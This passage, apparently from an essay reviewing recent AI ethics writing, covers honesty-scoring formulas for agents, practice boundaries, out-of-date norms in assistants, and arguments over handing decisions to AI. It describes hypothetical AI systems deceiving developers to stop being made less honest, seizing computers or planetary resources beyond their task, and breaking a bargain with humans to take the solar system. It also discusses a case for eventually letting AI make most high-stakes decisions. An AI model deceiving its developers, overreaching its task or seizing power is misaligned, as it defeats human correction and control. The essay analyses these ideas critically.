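The limit on the score for later honesty is lower than the limit for present honesty, say 4 points rather than 10. A lie that would make the agent as honest as possible from then on scores 0 + 4 = 4. An honest act that does little for later honesty scores 10 + 1 = 11, so the agent tells the truth. A slightly less frank answer could still score higher if it did a lot for later honesty, with 9 + 4 = 13.

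Without the limits, an AI system that tried to maximise its own lifetime honesty might deceive its developers to stop them from making it less honest. According to the essay, an advanced system may also find ways around a flat ban on lying. The formula avoids both problems only if honest acts usually lead to more honesty. The essay gives reasons to expect this but no experimental evidence.

It is also unclear where a practice ends. An AI mathematician might count taking over computers as part of doing mathematics, and an AI marriage counsellor on Mars might strip the Earth of resources to help one couple. The Gradient article suggests that careful, kind and honest conduct in every activity would prevent this. But corrupt police officers can promote loyalty by acting loyally, so an agent also needs a way to judge which practices deserve support. Their effect on everyone's welfare is an obvious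 candidate.

### Following norms that are out of date

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, generally favours good judgment over fixed rules but includes a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic wants Claude to think about ethics for itself while keeping a very strong default of conventional behaviour. If Claude's reasoning leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share, Claude should take this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong.

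This resembles Chappell's advice to the prudent utilitarian, who treats an argument for fraud as evidence that she has made a mistake. It has the same weakness when conventional opinion is wrong. In 1785 a model built this way could have repeated Bentham's case against executing men for having sex with one another, but it would have tended not to act on it.

AI systems might even slow the correction of such errors. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled people whose assistants learn their values and then influence them in turn. As conditions change, experience pulls a person towards values that suit the new conditions, while the assistant pulls her back towards its record of what she used to think. If we leave out chance and the influence of friends, the model gives a simple result when conditions change at a steady speed:

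gap between a person's values and current conditions = speed × (1 + *a*/*u*) / *e*

Here *a* is how strongly the assistant pulls on the person, *u* is how quickly it updates its record, and *e* is how quickly the person learns from experience. Suppose conditions move 1 unit a year and *e* is 0.1. Without an assistant, the person stays 10 units behind. With *a* at 0.2 and *u* at 0.05, she stays 50 units behind. If the assistant updates ten times as fast, the gap falls to 14 units.

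She may not notice the problem, because in the model people trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of date. The model assumes that some set of values suits each period best, and its numbers don't come from observing real users. Still, it shows how a faithful assistant could do harm without maximising anything. For example, an assistant faithful to English norms of 1860 would have helped husbands control their wives' property.

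### Should people hand decisions to AI?

The fear that people will hold on to bad values is central to the case for giving AI systems more authority. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) draws on this fear to argue for eventually letting AI systems make most high-stakes decisions.

The author, a utilitarian blogger, wrote the post as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation, but the post does not represent Forethought's position.

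Bentham's Bulldog argues that our society is probably making grave moral mistakes, since nearly every past society oppressed people for irrelevant reasons. If conscious AI systems become possible, they could vastly outnumber humans, and people might neglect their suffering as they have neglected animals' suffering. AI systems could also be wiser, kinder and quicker to decide than humans. Bentham's Bulldog wants them to pursue whatever is objectively good or, if nothing is, a compromise between reasonable moral views, which might not mean maximising welfare.

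According to the post, people should first have strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, have stable preferences, are good at philosophy and are willing to change their minds. The systems should also have handled smaller tasks well, such as running a company.

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) presents the opposing case. If AI systems can feel pleasure, utilitarianism counts their pleasure equally with ours. They might also produce far more pleasure from the same resources. Total welfare would then be highest if AI systems received nearly all resources, even if humans died out. The essay cites a proposal by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that would leave humans 0.01% of resources, and argues that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to bring about such a future.

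The philosophical point is strong, because nothing in total utilitarianism guarantees humans a place. The evidence about AI companies is weaker. It consists mainly of staff members' links to effective altruism and one researcher's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction if AI were morally superior. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names endorse extinction.

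It recommends "Eigenism", which gives more weight to the welfare of those to whom one is more closely connected. Whether this protects humans depends on the weights. If an AI system gets ten times as much welfare from a resource as a human does, giving its welfare a weight of 0.05 relative to the human's reduces its claim to half the human's. If it gets 100 times as much, the same weight leaves it with a claim five times the human's.

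A utilitarian also has reason not to rush a handover to AI. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to know within 500 years whether AI systems reliably pursue the right aims. If civilisation could last ten million years, waiting a century would give up only about 0.001% of that time, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of disaster would justify the wait. But Bentham's Bulldog also warns that efforts to prevent a handover now could make a good one less likely later.

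To reassure people who dislike the idea, the post suggests a bargain in which humans keep the solar system and AI systems decide what happens elsewhere. Humans would be in Ruth's position, giving up power first and relying on the other side to keep its word. If the AI systems later found that they could produce ten times as much welfare with the solar system's resources, their goal of maximising welfare would give them reason to take those resources, unless they still needed the trust of someone who would object. Humans could rely on the bargain only if the systems were firmly committed to keeping agreements. That commitment is harder to guarantee because the post also requires the systems to change their values in response to good arguments.
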